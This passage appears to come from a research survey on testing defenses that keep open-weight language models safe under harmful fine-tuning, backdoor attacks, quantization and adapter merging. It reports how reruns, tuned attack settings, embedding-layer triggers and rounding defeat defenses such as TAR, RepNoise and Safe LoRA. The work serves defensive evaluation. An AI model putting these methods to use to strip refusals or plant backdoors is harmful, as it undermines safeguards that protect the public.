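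The size of PATCHER's advantage in its main experiment depends on which model judges the answers. With the researchers' chosen judge, average attack success was about 51% for ordinary safety training and 21% for PATCHER. With four other judges, PATCHER's advantage was only 3 to 6 percentage points, mostly because they classified far fewer of the ordinary model's answers as harmful. PATCHER probably does help in that experiment, but it is much less certain that it helps a lot.

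### Plotting safety against training steps

Fu and Gao would have reached different conclusions if they had stopped retraining at different points. Before retraining, the attack success rate was 0% for both the cleaned adapter and the clean model. After one epoch the two rates were as far apart as possible, and after two they were identical again. A single measurement would have missed most of this, so it is better to plot the attack success rate against the number of training steps, with one line for the defended model and another for the comparison model.

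The horizontal distance between the two lines is often more informative than the final height. Let T(c) be the number of steps until the attack success rate first reaches some level c. The delay that a defense adds is

D(c) = T_defended(c) − T_comparison(c)

In Fu and Gao's 12-prompt tests, with c at 50%, the clean model takes 2 epochs to learn the backdoor. After one direction is removed from B, the backdoor returns one epoch sooner than that, so D is −1. Removing six directions from both factors gives a D of 0, and adding harmless directions gives +1. All three repaired models eventually reach 100%, so final results alone would not distinguish the repairs.

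The right comparison model depends on the claim. A claim that a repair has erased a backdoor should be tested against a clean model that never had one. A claim that a defense makes refusals more durable should be tested against a model with the same ordinary safety training and the same later training, but no defense. Comparing a defended model only with its own earlier score can make the defense look better or worse than it is. SaLoRA's 99% refusal rate is only four points above plain LoRA's 95%, while a defense that lets attack success rise to 30% may be working well if the comparison model's rate is 60%.

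Each training step moves the weights further at a higher learning rate. A curve at one learning rate can therefore be flat just because the rate is low, as the rank-32 results for PATCHER show. Researchers need curves at several rates and a score for the task being taught to tell a model that resists harmful training from one that has barely been trained. TamperTest, a shared benchmark, includes measures of the whole training trajectory for this purpose.

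## Repeated tests and shared benchmarks

Developers who test their own defense choose the attack settings, software and random seeds, and the PATCHER results showed how much these choices can matter. Other researchers can rerun a published test or run the same attacks on many defenses. Both checks tend to lower the estimate of how well a defense works. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, whereas outside teams have found resistance to only several hundred.

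### Two defenses that harden the whole model

The most detailed reruns concern RepNoise and TAR. Both change all of a model's weights before release, so neither is an adapter method.

RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove harmful information by making the model's internal activity on harmful text look like random noise. Its training minimizes

L = L_retain − αL_forget + βL_noise

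L_retain is the prediction error on ordinary text, and L_forget is the error on harmful answers. Because L_forget is subtracted, training makes harmful answers harder to predict. L_noise measures how far the model's activity on harmful text is from Gaussian noise, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The method's developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defense.

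TAR's main version removes knowledge relevant to weapons. It first pushes the model's activity on hazardous text toward random vectors, then simulates short attacks and trains against them:

L = λ_TR · mean[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The mean is taken over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model remains as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text. The test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous expertise. Guessing scores 25%. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions before TAR and 28.1% after it.

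### Rerunning the same attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published attacks on both defenses, using the models, code, data and settings the developers had released.

Researchers retested RepNoise, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code never shuffled the data and always picked the most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. The researchers reproduced that result, then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat with no defense.

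TAR showed the same problem. Of the attacks that Qi and colleagues reran, the TAR paper had reported that two failed completely and a third brought accuracy back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five different seeds, the best run of every attack exceeded 60% accuracy.

This matters because an attacker can try again. If a single run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

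1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five tries. A customer who damages a model by accident trains it once, so the average over runs is a reasonable measure of that risk. The worst run is more relevant for an attacker, who can try several times.

In TAR's case, a software fault had hidden some of the variation. The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* explains that a widely used data-loading tool replaced the researchers' random seeds with its own default, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used to train the defense. After the fault was corrected, protection was consistent for about 500 steps and varied from run to run between 500 and 1,000. The original paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims hundreds.

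### Changing the software and the settings

The choice of training software also affected the results. RepNoise's code trained the attacker's model to predict every token in the file, including the questions and the padding (filler that makes examples equally long). Qi and colleagues switched to a standard trainer from Hugging Face and trained on the answers only. The attack became more consistent, and RepNoise became about as vulnerable as the undefended model. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test examples appeared in the data its developers had used to train the defense and to attack it. It isn't obvious whether this overlap favored the defense or the attack, but it makes the original score an unreliable measure of performance on new questions.

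A small change to the learning-rate schedule turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that consistently succeeded, with no noticeable extra computation. Qi and colleagues chose the change after studying why TAR worked. Under some of the original settings, the attacker's training loss jumped sharply in the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. Their schedule avoided most of the jump and removed most of the protection. This is an adaptive attack in Athalye and colleagues' sense, even though it uses only ordinary training.

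Neither RepNoise nor TAR seems to have removed the information it targeted. RepNoise's model regained much of its willingness to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. TAR's model regained most of its WMDP accuracy after training on text it was meant to remember. Text that lacked the targeted knowledge could not have restored it if it had been removed. Fu and Gao similarly distinguished suppressing a backdoor from erasing it.

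The TAR paper reports a more favorable result from harmless training. After the protected model was trained on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The two findings are compatible because the economics run used a much lower learning rate, and the text that revived the hazardous knowledge came from a collection filtered for relevance to biology. How much a customer's harmless data weakens such a model's protection may depend on how close the data is to the forbidden subject.

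Scores also depended on how researchers asked the questions. TAR's first released model scored 24% on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%, without any attack. TAR's developers traced this to biology material accidentally included in the text they used to preserve general skills, and their corrected model no longer had the weakness.

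The corrected model had other problems, however. It often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The developers had used MMLU to measure general ability in these experiments. Most of the damage did not show up there, since the MMLU score fell only from 65.7% to 55.0% in the rerun. The model also complied with 18.8% of requests in a general set of harmful prompts, up from 4.3%.

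### An average over 26 attacks

The revised TAR paper has one of the broadest developer-run tests in this literature. For biology, it runs 26 attacks three times each, most of them for 500 steps. The attacks vary in data, optimizer, learning rate and other settings. TAR clearly made many of them less effective, with average accuracy after the attacks of 35.2%, compared with 61.3% to 66.0% for four other methods.

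But only two of the 26 attacks train an adapter, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that robustness to adapter-based fine-tuning varies. Qi and colleagues found that the LoRA attack they repeated largely defeated the defense. A likely reason is that all six attacks simulated during TAR's training for biology changed every weight rather than training an adapter.

An average over many attacks can hide a defense's failure against a few of them. Suppose 24 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average is (24 × 30 + 2 × 65)/26, or 32.7%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker who can choose the method will get 65%.

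TAR's developers added to the list attacks that had broken earlier versions of the defense, then trained it against one of them. This lowered accuracy after that type of attack from 58.7% to 29.7% and improved the overall average by almost ten points. Training on past failures is good engineering, but the final test therefore includes a type of attack the defense was trained against.

The version of TAR that protects refusals has much weaker results. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, the protected model was easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. These figures are more relevant to safety adapters than the WMDP scores, because a safety adapter is also meant to preserve refusals.

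### What carries over to adapter methods

These experiments show that protecting every weight of a model does not necessarily protect it from an attacker who adds a small adapter, but they don't show how Safe LoRA, SaLoRA or a refusal-trained adapter would fare in a rerun. The lessons about testing still apply to those methods. Safe LoRA's projection always gives the same output for the same update, but the fine-tuning before it varies between runs. A fair test would therefore train the harmful adapter several times with different seeds, repair each one and report the worst result alongside the average. The gap between the undefended results that *Safe LoRA* reports for supposedly identical settings suggests that the variation could be large.

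Qi and colleagues compare a good safety claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They do not conclude that developers must defeat every possible attack. The developers of an adapter method could make a similarly limited claim, such as that it protects against one pass of training on a customer's file with up to 5% harmful examples. Other researchers could then test that claim without arguing over whether their attack was fair.

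### Repairs tested against other researchers' attacks

Rerunning a paper's own attack shows whether its result is stable. A cross-test pairs a defense with an attack from a different paper, which is closer to what an operator will face. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested Antidote and Safe LoRA against BackdoorUnalign, the hidden-trigger attack described earlier. In a single pass, Antidote uses harmful examples to score the model's weights and sets to zero those that appear responsible for harmful behavior.

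The table shows attack success rates before and after each repair, on base models and on instruction-trained ("instruct") models.

| Model | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, without trigger | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Llama 3B, base | 74% to 62% | 12% to 14% | 64% to 98% | 4% to 88% |
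| Llama 3B, instruct | 80% to 70% | 0% to 2% | 84% to 44% | 0% to 0% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 62% to 36% | 0% to 0% | 70% to 70% | 0% to 0% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 8% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 4% to 6% | 0% to 0% |

Safe LoRA lowered the triggered rate on four of the five models, but the attack still succeeded 36% to 70% of the time on three of those four. Antidote did much better on one model, the instruction-trained Llama, but made its base version far worse.

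Each rate comes from only 50 prompts. If the tests before and after repair are treated as independent samples, a drop from 74% to 62% has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Safe LoRA's 26-point drop on the base Qwen model and Antidote's 40-point drop are much more convincing. The attack's strength also varied between experiments. On the instruction-trained Qwen model, it succeeded on 56% of triggered prompts in another part of the survey but on only 4% and 8% here, so the repairs had little to fix.

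The test behind Antidote's jump from 4% to 88% counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is nonsense. Li and colleagues think the pruning removed weights the model needed for normal behavior, and the model nearly stopped working. The 88% therefore shows that Antidote ruined the model's refusals, but not that the model gave useful answers to 88% of harmful requests. Either outcome would be unacceptable to an operator who had applied the repair as a precaution.

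They suggest that projection was less destructive because it adjusts an update, whereas pruning deletes weights. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it, because the methods also differ in how they identify what is harmful. They also recommend checking how well a model refuses harmful requests before choosing a repair. Safe LoRA and Antidote are both meant to recover safe behavior from what the model already has, and a base model may have little to recover.

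Some defenses in the survey failed simply because they didn't edit the part of the model that held the attack. In another cross-test, the attack hid its trigger in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the model processes it. Safe LoRA edits adapter weights and Antidote edits later layers, so neither could reach the trigger directly. Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor in only one of six experiments. The attack also worked at least 98% of the time on models that RepNoise had hardened beforehand. These backdoors changed the model's answers in text-classification tasks, not its refusals, so the result is better evidence of where a repair can act than of how well Safe LoRA protects refusals.

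### TamperBench

A cross-test that uses only one setting per attack may still understate what an attacker can do. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search for damaging settings separately for each model. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms, and one disturbs its internal activity while it runs.

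For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings. It then reports the most harmful result that leaves the model reasonably capable:

maximize H(attack_s(θ)) over settings s, subject to U(attack_s(θ)) ≥ 0.9 U(θ)

H is the score from StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. U is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model that scored 45% before the attack must score at least 40.5% after it, which is 90% of its original accuracy.

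Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but gives few correct answers. In one case, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model would have a high attack success rate but would help a criminal much less than readers would expect from that rate.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on every model. Training an adapter was almost as effective as training all the weights, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82. The most effective attack, which averaged 0.84, fine-tuned the model to put another goal ahead of refusing. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone did not protect the models.

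Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. Among these, TAR showed the clearest improvement, reducing the worst score by 0.12. But its model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Because the limit on lost ability is relative to a model's accuracy before the attack, an attack on TAR's model only had to keep accuracy above about 16%.

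They also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. The results do not support a firm ranking:

- TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but did not help on the other two models.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, and harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

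Hossain and colleagues tuned the attacks in this comparison but ran each defense with the default settings from its paper. To make the comparison fairer, they then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker LoRA attack, a short run on data that was only 2% harmful. Without a defense, the harmfulness score after this attack was 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and the base Llama model. Tuned Booster lowered it to 0.07 on Qwen but only to 0.41 on Llama. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every tuned and untuned version still scored at least 0.82.

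The weak attack resembles a customer accidentally including a few harmful examples in their fine-tuning data, and a provider worried about this has good reason to tune a defense against it. The strong attack is a better guide for someone about to publish the model's weights.

TamperBench does not test Safe LoRA or other repairs that a provider applies after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues focus on defenses applied before release because the developer of an open model cannot make users run a repair afterwards. That focus is suitable for open-weight models, but companies that host fine-tuning still lack comparable figures for the methods they are most likely to use.

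### The timing of failure and attacks without training

The TamperTest benchmark follows the whole training run, so it measures both whether safety fails and how much training that takes. The highest score in a search shows only whether safety can fail. For example, TAR's protection became unreliable after about 500 steps, so tests at 400 and 1,000 steps could give opposite results on the same model. A developer who knows the point of failure can compare it with the amount of training that a particular attacker could carry out.

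An attacker who holds a model's weights can also choose attacks that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues reported in 2026 that simple attacks of this type defeat some defenses designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, so they call for broader tests. TAR's results make this finding plausible. Even before any fine-tuning, its refusal version was more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts than the ordinary model, and changing the question format was enough to reveal knowledge in its first biology model.

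### The limits of a fixed list

A shared benchmark makes it harder for developers to make their method look good by testing it against a weak attack. TamperBench also adjusts each attack's settings to the model, but it searches only within nine kinds of attack, none of which is based on an analysis of how a particular defense works. A general list would not include, for example, Lee and colleagues' spread attack, which they designed to survive the deletion of an update's two strongest directions.

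Developers can also train their defenses against the attacks on a published list. TAR improved by 29 points on the attack that its developers added to training, which shows how much a defense can gain on a known test. That gain may extend to related attacks, as it partly did for TAR, but a benchmark can show this only if it withholds some attacks or adds new ones. Li and colleagues therefore call for testing with both standard benchmarks and attackers who know the defense. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public, though most adapter repairs have no secret that serves as a key.

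For these repairs, a benchmark would need to place the defense inside the search. TamperBench measures H(attack_s(θ)), the harmfulness of the model straight after the attack. A provider that runs Safe LoRA on every customer's adapter needs to know the largest value of

H(repair(attack_s(θ)))

over the settings and data that a customer can control, while the repaired model remains useful. The setting that does the most damage before the repair may not be the one that leaves the most damage after it. The spread attack, for example, stood out from ordinary attacks only once the defender had tried to repair the model.

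## Tests after quantization

Operators often quantize a model before serving it, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. Adapter-based safety methods also work through small weight changes, so rounding could undo a safety fix that passed every test before quantization.

### How rounding treats a small change

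A 4-bit weight can take one of 16 values. Many quantization methods divide the weights into groups and space these values evenly over each group's range. If a group's weights run from 0.40 to 0.70, the values are 0.02 apart.

Suppose quantization rounds weights to multiples of 0.02. A safety update that raises a weight from 0.500 to 0.504 is lost, because both numbers round to 0.50. If the same update raises another weight from 0.508 to 0.512, the rounded value goes from 0.50 to 0.52, so a change of 0.004 becomes a change of 0.02. When the weights are spread evenly between permitted values, about one in five changes its rounded value. The average change is still 0.004, but it comes entirely from that fifth of the weights, and which weights those are is largely accidental. At 8 bits, the permitted values are only about 0.0012 apart, so the update spans more than three steps and mostly survives.

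Rounding is more destructive if the original weights already sit on permitted values, because it then erases any change smaller than half a step. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) may have come close to this case in *DAQ*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to write in a distinctive conversational style and then rounded it to an 8-bit format. Its style score, out of 2, fell from 1.709 to 1.081, while its score for general ability hardly changed. When they chose the rounding scale that gave the smallest squared error in the weights, the style score fell as low as 0.260, close to the base model's 0.215. DeepSeek had released the base weights in an 8-bit format, so the most accurate scale may have returned many weights to their starting values. Choosing a scale that preserved the direction of as many weight changes as possible brought the style score back to 1.718. The experiment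 measured style rather than refusal, but rounding could erase a safety update of similar size in the same way.

### Where the adapter meets the rounding

The order of the steps determines whether the safety update goes through the rounding at all. Let Q stand for rounding, and leave out the adapter's scaling factor. An operator who loads an unquantized safety adapter on a quantized base runs

Q(W₀) + BA

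If only the base model is quantized after training, the adapter's weights stay the same, but the base is no longer the one the adapter was trained on. QLoRA, a common memory-saving method, avoids this mismatch by training the adapter on a quantized base.

An operator who merges the adapter before quantizing runs

Q(W₀ + BA)

and the rounding can then erase or enlarge parts of the update. *QA-LoRA* (2023) offers a way to merge without a second rounding. It limits the adapter to changes that are identical for every weight in a group, so the operator can make them exactly by shifting the group's permitted values.

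In the third arrangement, the operator quantizes the model first and then repairs it. The operator can then tailor the repair to any damage quantization caused, but may have to quantize the repair too if the final model has to stay small.

### What happens to refusals in aligned models

Most measurements of refusal after quantization use ordinary chat models aligned without a safety adapter. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 21.0% with 4-bit weights, and to 25.7% when the activations were also 4-bit. Adding random noise to the weights instead raised it to between 14.7% and 16.7%, depending on the amount of noise.

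A hundred steps of extra safety training before quantization lowered the rate with 4-bit weights from 21.0% to 9.0%. Liu and colleagues then added a short stage that makes small random changes to the most sensitive layers and adjusts the weights according to how each change affects safety. The rate stayed at 9.0% with 4-bit weights and fell from 14.7% to 12.3% when activations were also 4-bit. Most of the improvement came from the hundred steps of safety training.

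*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality rose, or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while the text-quality score rose by 8.5. By contrast, with the 4-bit format Q4_K_M, the refusal rate measured by an AI judge changed by less than 3 points on every model.

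Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave three small chat models 400 jailbreak prompts each. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya began its reply with a few compliant words, it produced harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% at full precision. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

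Kaya then used matched controls to test whether any change of the same size would have had these effects. Some controls shuffled the rounding errors within each group of weights, and others replaced them with random noise.

| Change to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | −10.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Average of six random controls | −1.1 points | +0.4 points |
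| Rounding error with its sign reversed | +3.7 points | −3.0 points |

The figures are changes in the share of harmful or compliant answers. The effects of the reversed errors were not statistically significant on their own, but each differed clearly from the effect of the actual rounding. The effect therefore depended on the particular errors, not just their size. Individual controls for Llama varied widely around their average, from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so an unlucky random change could also have a considerable effect.

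This may help explain why the studies disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 23 and 21 points, respectively. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made almost no difference and GPTQ made it comply 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different software to produce the quantized files. Evidently, the name of the quantization method is a poor guide to how a particular file will behave.

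Kaya found no statistically significant change in the overall rate at 8 bits. When the reply had already begun, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but about as many changed in one direction as in the other. An operator who tries only a few prompts could easily mistake these changes for a loss of safety, or miss a real loss.

### Why low perplexity is not enough

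Operators often check a quantized model by its perplexity, which is low when the model predicts ordinary text well. Perplexity averages over every token, and few of those tokens relate to harmful requests. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, and rounding the weights can change those tokens without noticeably changing perplexity.

Kaya tested this by applying only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B. This raised perplexity on the model's own harmless answers by about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, but the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Liu and colleagues' results also show that perplexity can rank models wrongly by safety. Their model with 4-bit weights had a perplexity of 9.0 but was less safe on all three of their measures than a version with random noise and a perplexity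 of 13.9.

Alignment can raise perplexity. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 6.14 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 7.23 for the aligned version. The aligned version scored higher on SafetyBench, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe content, with 62.6% against 50.3% for the base version. A quantized model could therefore improve its perplexity by drifting back toward the less safe base model.

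### Quantizing with safety as a goal

Wee and colleagues designed a quantization objective to prevent this drift. Before rounding, their method applies adjustable transformations that make the weights easier to round, and it chooses them to minimize

L = D(p_aligned ‖ p_quantized) − αD(p_base ‖ p_quantized)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term moves the quantized model closer to the aligned one, and the second moves it away from the base model. To keep the calculation stable, the first term covers only the 500 tokens most likely under the aligned model, and the second covers only the 500 on which the aligned and base models differ most.

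With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench using Wee and colleagues' method and 57.5% using the best ordinary method. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 8.41 against 8.29. The SafetyBench gain was only 0.3 points on Qwen2-7B, and on Llama it depended on α. The Llama score fell to 58.1% when α was 0.5 instead of 0.75, the value used for the main results. SafetyBench also measures knowledge more than behavior, and a model that recognises a harmful request may still comply with it. Wee and colleagues tested refusals separately on Qwen2-7B, where their method had the lowest attack success rate of those they compared.

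*Q-realign* uses the rounding step to repair a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, train a simple classifier for each layer of the original aligned model to separate its internal activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones. They then tune how the quantizer scales and clips the fine-tuned model's numbers, using 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. For each prompt, the layer's loss is

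(1 − y)‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + yλ log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. W and h are the layer's weights and activity before rounding, and Ŵ and ĥ are the same quantities afterwards. The numbers w and b define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the strength of the safety term. On harmless prompts, the loss favors settings that reproduce the layer's output. On harmful prompts, it favors settings that push the activity further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model would usually refuse.

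In the main test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on Alpaca data that was 10% harmful. *Q-realign* at 8 bits lowered the share of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With the same proportion of harmful data, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% on Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

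With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, 13.6% of Llama's answers were harmful. With both at 4 bits, only 2.9% were harmful, but accuracy had dropped to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly discount the 2.9% figure because the answers had become less coherent.

In the same comparison, the *Safe LoRA* model gave 34.0% harmful answers at the 10% share. But Tan and colleagues did not quantize this model, so the result does not show how *Safe LoRA* would perform after quantization.

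### Repairing a model that is already quantized

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, in several ways and then tried to restore their refusals. The table shows attack success rates for Llama, which had a rate of 0.3% before quantization. When a method involved training, they trained on harmless conversations.

| Method | Training involved | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
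|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | None | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| AQLM | Fine-tuning to improve the rounded model | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT | All weights, with rounding simulated | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA | An adapter on a quantized base | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| *Q-resafe* | Safety patch | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

For the three methods that involve ordinary training, going from 8 bits to 4 changed the results by less than 2 points. Much of their safety loss at both widths may therefore come from the training rather than the rounding, as it did in the unquantized models that harmless fine-tuning weakened.

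Elsewhere, the paper compares a rate of 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ with the original model's 0.3%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 42.4% comes from an attack that varies how the model chooses its next token. Under that attack, the unquantized Llama's rate was already between 18.2% and 29.8%. With matching settings, 4-bit AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 points, a real loss of safety but much smaller than the comparison with 0.3% implies.

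To make the patch, Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and quantized models. They then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own, using a low-rank update:

Q_patched = Q₀ + Round(M ⊙ AB)

Here Q₀ is the matrix of quantized weights, and A and B are the update's thin matrices. M has a 1 for each weight the patch may change and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The method picks the weights that seem to matter most for safety and revises this choice during training. It also rounds the update as it trains, so training already accounts for the final rounding.

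The patch also worked on three widely used quantization formats, lowering attack success rates from 19.2–35.2% to 5.2–6.0%. By default it is allowed to change 60% of the weights, and reducing this to 20% raised the attack success rate on Llama from 1.8% to 13.9%. On a model quantized with QLoRA, selecting which weights to change saved time but did not make the model safer. The same kind of preference training without selection reached the same 2.4% rate as *Q-resafe*, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2.

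The patch may also be large. The paper lists its rank as 2,048 in one place and 128 in another. At rank 2,048, the update for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer contains as many numbers as the layer itself.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests with 100 harmful fine-tuning examples. After training on them, the unquantized Llama had an attack success rate of 80.3%, and the 4-bit models from the three methods that involve training had rates between 81.9% and 95.7%. *Q-resafe*'s rate was 14.1%. On Gemma, the unquantized model's rate was 70.0%, the three methods' rates were between 66.0% and 75.9%, and *Q-resafe*'s was 11.0%.

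The procedure suggests a narrower reading of these results than strong resistance to an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe the patch as taking only the prompts from the harmful dataset and using the original model's answers as training targets, so the provider would be replacing the harmful answers with safer ones. This may be a good way to repair a model, but it does not test what happens when someone later trains the patched model on the harmful answers.

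### Testing the file that will be served

No published study appears to test *Safe LoRA*, a refusal-trained safety adapter or a merged safety delta after ordinary quantization. The evidence comes mainly from fully aligned models, although some experiments resemble one of the three deployments.

| Studies | What the researchers quantized | Closest deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Kadadekar; Kaya; Wee and colleagues | Aligned chat models without a separate adapter | Merged before quantization, since the safety training is already in the weights |
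| Yu and colleagues | A model fine-tuned for style | Merged before quantization, but without a safety test |
| Tan and colleagues | Models that LoRA fine-tuning had made less safe | Quantization after fine-tuning, with the rounding step as the repair |
| Chen and colleagues | Aligned chat models | Repair after quantization; the QLoRA tests use an adapter on a quantized base, but not a safety adapter |

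The closest test of a merged adapter is in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which merges adapters into the base model before rounding its weights to 8 and 4 bits. Those adapters are meant to make a model forget particular information, so the results don't show how quantization affects refusals.

For projection defenses, there is at least a mathematical reason for concern. If C is *Safe LoRA*'s projector and ΔW is the customer's update, rounding the merged result gives

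Q(W₀ + CΔW) = W₀ + CΔW + E

where E is the rounding error. The projector constrains only the customer's update, not E. Rounding could likewise write to the directions that SaLoRA protects during training. It could also erase some of the harmful changes that a repair had missed, so the algebra does not predict whether the model will become more or less safe.

A direct test must compare the damaged and repaired models, each before and after quantization. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 45% to 9% at full precision, but only from 50% to 30% after quantization. The repair's benefit would then shrink from 36 percentage points to 20. Testing only the quantized repaired model would show the 30% rate, but not how much of the benefit remained.

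An operator also has to test the exact file that will be served, with the same adapter and software, and compare it with the full-precision original on the same prompts. According to research that Wee and colleagues cite, some unsafe behavior appears only after quantization. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows. At 4 bits, Kaya recommends testing every version separately, because none of the measurements in that study predicted which versions would change.

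## Tests with other adapters loaded or merged

Operators often combine adapters, for example to give one model skills in mathematics, coding and medicine. The adapters usually change many of the same weight matrices, so adding one can affect refusals even if its training had nothing to do with safety. A safety adapter that works well alone may protect the model less once an operator adds others.

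### Ways of combining adapters

The simplest method adds the updates together. If ΔWᵢ is the update from adapter i and λᵢ is the weight given to it, the combined layer is

W = W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ

Setting every λ to 1 gives a plain sum, and setting every λ to 1/n gives an equal average. Task arithmetic multiplies the whole sum by a single number, which the operator usually chooses by trying several values on validation data.

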